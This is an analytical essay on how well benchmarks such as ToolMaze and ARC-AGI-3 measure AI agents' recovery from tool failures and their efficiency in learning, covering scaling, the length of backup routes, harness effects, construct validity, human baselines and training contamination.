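The ToolMaze result is weaker than its precise ratio suggests. Three of the six models belong to the Qwen family, and size made little difference among them. From the 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model to the 397-billion-parameter one, baseline success rose from 41.5% to 42.0% and the average recovery rate from 29.5% to 29.6%. When the prompt warned about faults, the recovery rate rose from 32.1% to 35.3% between the same two models, and a second set of baseline scores rose from 38.0% to 44.5%. Both baseline gains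 are far below 17.85 points, so most of the trend must come from differences between families. GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro had much higher baseline scores, but other companies built them with different data and methods.

Size is also a poor measure of ability. When tools worked, Qwen3.6, with 27 billion parameters, did as well as the Qwen3.5 model with 397 billion. The larger model uses only 17 billion parameters at a time, so its total size overstates the computation behind each word. In *Hell or High Water*, Llama 3.1 scored 42.3% and Llama 3.3 scored 64.0% on tasks without faults, though both have 70 billion parameters.

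The two measures in the ratio also differ in how much they can improve. The recovery rate is an average over four kinds of fault. The smaller Qwen3.5 model already recovered from 75% of temporary open faults, so it could gain at most 25 points there, while even DeepSeek-V4-Pro recovered from only about 12% of silent faults without a warning. On permanent open faults, where there was more room for models to differ, the larger Qwen3.5 model's recovery rate was 5.5 points higher than the smaller one's, but its baseline was only 0.5 points higher. That gain could be due to chance, but it is the opposite of the overall pattern.

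A better test is to compare models that do about equally well when nothing breaks. GLM-5.1, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro all had baseline scores between 69% and 76%, but their average recovery rates with a warning were 37%, 47% and 57%. Part of Gemini's lead came from stopping correctly on tasks with no backup route. Even so, the baseline scores would not have predicted these differences.

In ToolMaze, models that succeeded more often without a fault also tended to succeed more often with one. Across all nine models, the correlation between the success rate without a fault and the average rate with one is about 0.8, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. But stronger models didn't keep a larger share of their successes when faults were introduced. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest success rate without a fault and kept 28% of its successes, while GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro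 kept 45%.

Even if every model kept the same share of its successes under faults, improvements in a model's score would be smaller with faults than without them. Suppose faults always turn 60% of an agent's successes into failures. A model that improves from 40% to 60% with working tools will improve only from 16% to 24% with faults. It gains 8 points instead of 20, although its resilience hasn't changed.

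### How much of the drop comes from longer tasks

A longer backup route lowers an agent's success rate even if no single step is harder. If an agent gets each step right 90% of the time and any mistake ruins the task, it completes five steps in 59% of runs (0.9⁵) and eight steps in 43% (0.9⁸). This is a relative drop of 27%, even though the agent has no special weakness in recovering. For an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, the same three extra steps would cause a relative drop of only 3%.

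This calculation can be run in reverse to estimate how many extra steps would explain the drops in ToolMaze. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 79% of the tasks that have an alternative sequence of tools. These tasks average 6.66 steps, which implies a success rate of about 96.5% per step. When a tool failed permanently with an error message, Claude solved 23%. At 96.5% per step, it would take about 35 extra steps to lower the score from 79% to 23%.

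| Extra steps needed to explain the drop | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GLM-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup is one substitute | 2 | 3 | 11 |
| Backup is another sequence of tools | 15 | 29 | 35 |

Replacing one tool with another should add only a step or two, so task length can explain DeepSeek-V4-Pro's small loss and perhaps GLM-5.1's. Length can't explain the losses on alternative sequences, because no valid route through those tasks has more than ten steps and Zhu and colleagues allowed up to 25 in every run.

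The calculation assumes that the steps on the backup route are as easy as the original ones. If they are harder, the drop could still come from their difficulty rather than from trouble recovering. Telling the agent at the start that the tool is missing would help separate these two causes, but ToolMaze doesn't include that condition.

Task length explains even less of the drop from silent faults. Fixing a temporary silent fault takes one extra call. At Claude Sonnet 4.6's usual reliability, that call would lower its success rate by about 3 points, but the rate fell from 77% to 6%, mostly because the model did nothing about the false value.

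Wang and colleagues found that longer backup routes were no harder, but this is weak evidence against the argument from length because the routes differed by only a call or two. If each call succeeds 90% of the time, one extra call would lower a score of 40% to 36%. GPT-4o scored 2.6 points lower with the longer backups, with a margin of error of about 7 points, so the result is consistent with either a small effect of length or none.

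Wang and colleagues found low agreement between models on which questions they failed, at 0.246 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. If the failures came only from hard questions, different models should mostly fail on the same ones, so Wang and colleagues take the low agreement as a sign that the models' behaviour caused the failures. But two models could face different backup routes for the same question, which would also lower their agreement.

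### Chollet's definition and ARC-AGI-3

François Chollet, an AI researcher and co-founder of the ARC Prize, defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. He considers skill alone weak evidence of intelligence because it can come from long practice or built-in knowledge. Suppose two agents each convert 95 of 100 prices correctly during an outage, but one worked out the method in two attempts while the other trained on a million simulated outages. The first agent is more intelligent by Chollet's definition, even though their scores are equal.

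Chollet's ARC tests, which began in 2019, are meant to measure this efficiency. In the first two versions, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, uses simple games instead. The paper that introduced the games, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

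The player gets no instructions. It has to explore the game, work out how the objects behave, infer the goal, and plan its moves, which makes the task more like a MacGyver problem than an outage.

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) presents the number of actions a player takes as a way to compare how efficiently people and AI systems learn. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the score for each level is:

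Level score = (human actions ÷ agent's actions)², up to a maximum of 1

If the human baseline is 10 actions and the agent takes 20, it scores 25%. If it takes 100, it scores 1%. The score counts only actions that change the game, so the agent can think for any length of time without penalty. Later levels have more weight.

An agent that finished every level with 26% more actions than the human baseline would score 62.7%, so the score isn't the percentage of games solved.

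These are results on ARC Prize's standard harness, using games that are not public:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (the best score at the March 2026 release) | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% |

The 0.50% figure comes from the April revision of the *ARC-AGI-3* paper. At launch, The Decoder reported a best score of 0.37%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports GPT-5.5's result, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports the next two results.

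### Why a low score may not be a fixed limit

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels when it ran on a harness with OpenAI's context management. The organisers had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people, even on games they could solve. In March, the ARC-AGI-3 scores had also looked like good evidence that language models couldn't learn unfamiliar rules, but that conclusion was untenable six months later.

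ARC Prize suggests that scores can rise so quickly because a leading model usually plays about as efficiently as a person once it understands how a game works. Before that, it may make almost no progress, so a modest improvement in working out the rules could cause a large jump in the score.

The same caution applies to tests with failing tools. GPT-5.5 was among the strongest models on ToolMaze but scored less than 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3. ToolMaze's scaling result covers models from early 2026, and later models may not follow the same trend.

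But GPT-6 Astra's success doesn't show that it can recover from a broken tool. In ARC-AGI-3, the same action in the same situation always has the same result, and the game never shows the player false information. An agent can therefore excel without questioning what it sees, a skill that tasks with silent faults require. ARC Prize acknowledges that the games have a narrow format and don't represent the complexity of the real world, and it doesn't claim that Astra is AGI.

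### How much credit belongs to the model

GPT-6 Astra has two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 because ARC Prize tested it with two harnesses. The standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses features the model's maker designed for it. For Astra, these features preserve its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and summarise long conversations (OpenAI calls this summarising "compaction").

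| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with its own context management and no reasoning effort than it did on the standard harness at maximum effort. TNW also notes that many news reports, including its own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, even though the two scores came from different harnesses. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a large improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%.

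The harness matters so much because an agent needs to remember what it has learned. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Bigio and Sanders examined why GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again. The model could still see its past moves and brief notes, but the harness deleted the oldest parts of this record once it passed 175,000 characters. When they kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

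A harness can also supply the solution. The Decoder describes tests with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-designed harness, and 0% on an unfamiliar game. The harness's designers had built their own strategy into it, so much of the credit for the 97.1% belongs to them.

Chollet makes a similar distinction in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He objects to harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings available to every user, as long as the tester reports them and their cost. By this standard, Astra's 99.9% is legitimate, because memory doesn't tell the agent the rules of a game. But both the 99.9% and the 62.7% measure the model together with its context management, since the standard harness also determines what the model can remember.

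In another experiment, Astra could write and run code while it played. For a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program to find a route, then one for combat and another for moving patrols. It also wrote a program to check its predictions against what happened. This is a good example of an agent making the tools it lacks, but ARC Prize warns against comparing the result with the human tests, where the players could not run code.

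### Whether constraint tests measure one ability

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. A test of resourcefulness might instead measure how well an agent words its searches, how much it remembers, or how long it keeps trying. All three help during an outage, but an agent could have one without the others.

*Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that a high score on the first ARC test may not carry over to problems with a different structure, because each puzzle asks for the simplest rule that fits the examples and has one correct solution. Tool-failure tests also have a narrow structure. In ToolMaze, software breaks a tool in one of four ways, and the designers listed every backup route in advance.

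If different constraint tests measure a shared ability, a model that does well on one should usually do well on another. Neither Zhu and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues report a correlation between tests, and the published results have too few models in common to calculate one. ToolMaze shares only two models with the main panel in Ye's scheduling test, and *Hell or High Water* shares none with either. The two shared models, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, were almost tied in ToolMaze when tools failed. But in the scheduling test, GPT-5.5 completed 87% of turns after a new group of tools took over, compared with 66% for DeepSeek.

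Another check is whether the scores say anything that a general index doesn't. Ye compares four models with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines results from many public benchmarks. GPT-5.5 scored 56 on the index, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 44, MiMo-V2.5 37 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite 36. These are the correlations between the index and Ye's measures:

| Measure in the scheduling test | Correlation with the index |
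|---|---|
| Set-shifting accuracy | −0.2 |
| Set-shifting accuracy, with advice on switching tools | 0.9 |
| Share of turns with no working tool after a change to a new group | −0.8 |

The same test can look unrelated to general ability or closely tied to it, depending on the measure and the prompt. None of these correlations is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, because with only four models a correlation has to exceed 0.95. Haznitrama and colleagues found a weak correlation across ten models between card sorting and switching tasks in a conversation, but this is also inconclusive.

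A useful study would need many more models, about 29 for an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5. Even 29 may be too few, because that figure assumes the models are independent, and models from one company often share data and training methods.

Neither ToolMaze nor *Hell or High Water* tests whether its scores predict how agents cope with failures at work, which is the most important check for users. A company could do this by testing several agents on a benchmark, then recording how often each one finishes its ordinary work during real outages. Until someone does, a 50% recovery rate in a simulation shouldn't be read as a 50% chance of recovery at work.

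### Comparisons with people

If a broken tool also halves people's success rate, the drop in an agent's score is little evidence of a weakness specific to AI. Neither Zhu and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues report scores for people attempting their tasks, so their results can't show whether the weakness is specific to AI.

ARC-AGI-3 has human results from about 500 members of the public who weren't chosen for their skill at puzzles. But the meaning of "human level" depends on which people a tester counts. ARC Prize says humans can solve 100% of the games, which doesn't mean that every person solved every game. When it compares Astra with people, it uses the median number of actions among players who completed a level, which leaves out those who failed.

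The scoring formula sets a higher standard by using the second-best of ten first-time players as its baseline, according to The Decoder. OpenAI estimates that the average person in the tests scored 48% on that scale. Astra's 62.7% therefore looks well below human level when compared with the 100%, but above it when compared with the 48%. The second comparison is rough because OpenAI reported its estimate alongside results on the public games, while Astra's score comes from private ones.

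### Exposure to similar tasks in training

A model can do well on a new puzzle because it was trained on many puzzles like it. Keeping the test games private stops a model from memorising their solutions, but it doesn't stop a company from training on games in the same format.

The Decoder notes that Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after ARC-AGI-3 and its format became public. Results on Witness, an independent, private set of interactive puzzles by Guanghan Ning, give some reason to suspect that Anthropic trained the model on similar games. Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. In one Witness game with common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before making a move. In another, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning says this pattern fits training on games of that type, though neither the timing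 nor the Witness results show what data Anthropic used.

Tests with failing tools face the same risk. Wang and colleagues chose meaningless function names partly so that agents couldn't rely on code they had seen in training, but the test's format is still recognizable. A later model could learn that an error message in this benchmark always means there is another way to solve the task, and its score would rise even if it handled real outages no better. Zhu and colleagues have published ToolMaze's tasks and code, so future models may train on the same tool failures.

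A tester could check whether a model's improvement comes from familiarity with the test by comparing its gain on the published faults with its gain on new, private ones. If the score rises by 30 points on the published faults and 5 on the private ones, most of the improvement probably comes from familiarity. Similar gains on both would be better evidence that the model had learned to recover from faults.
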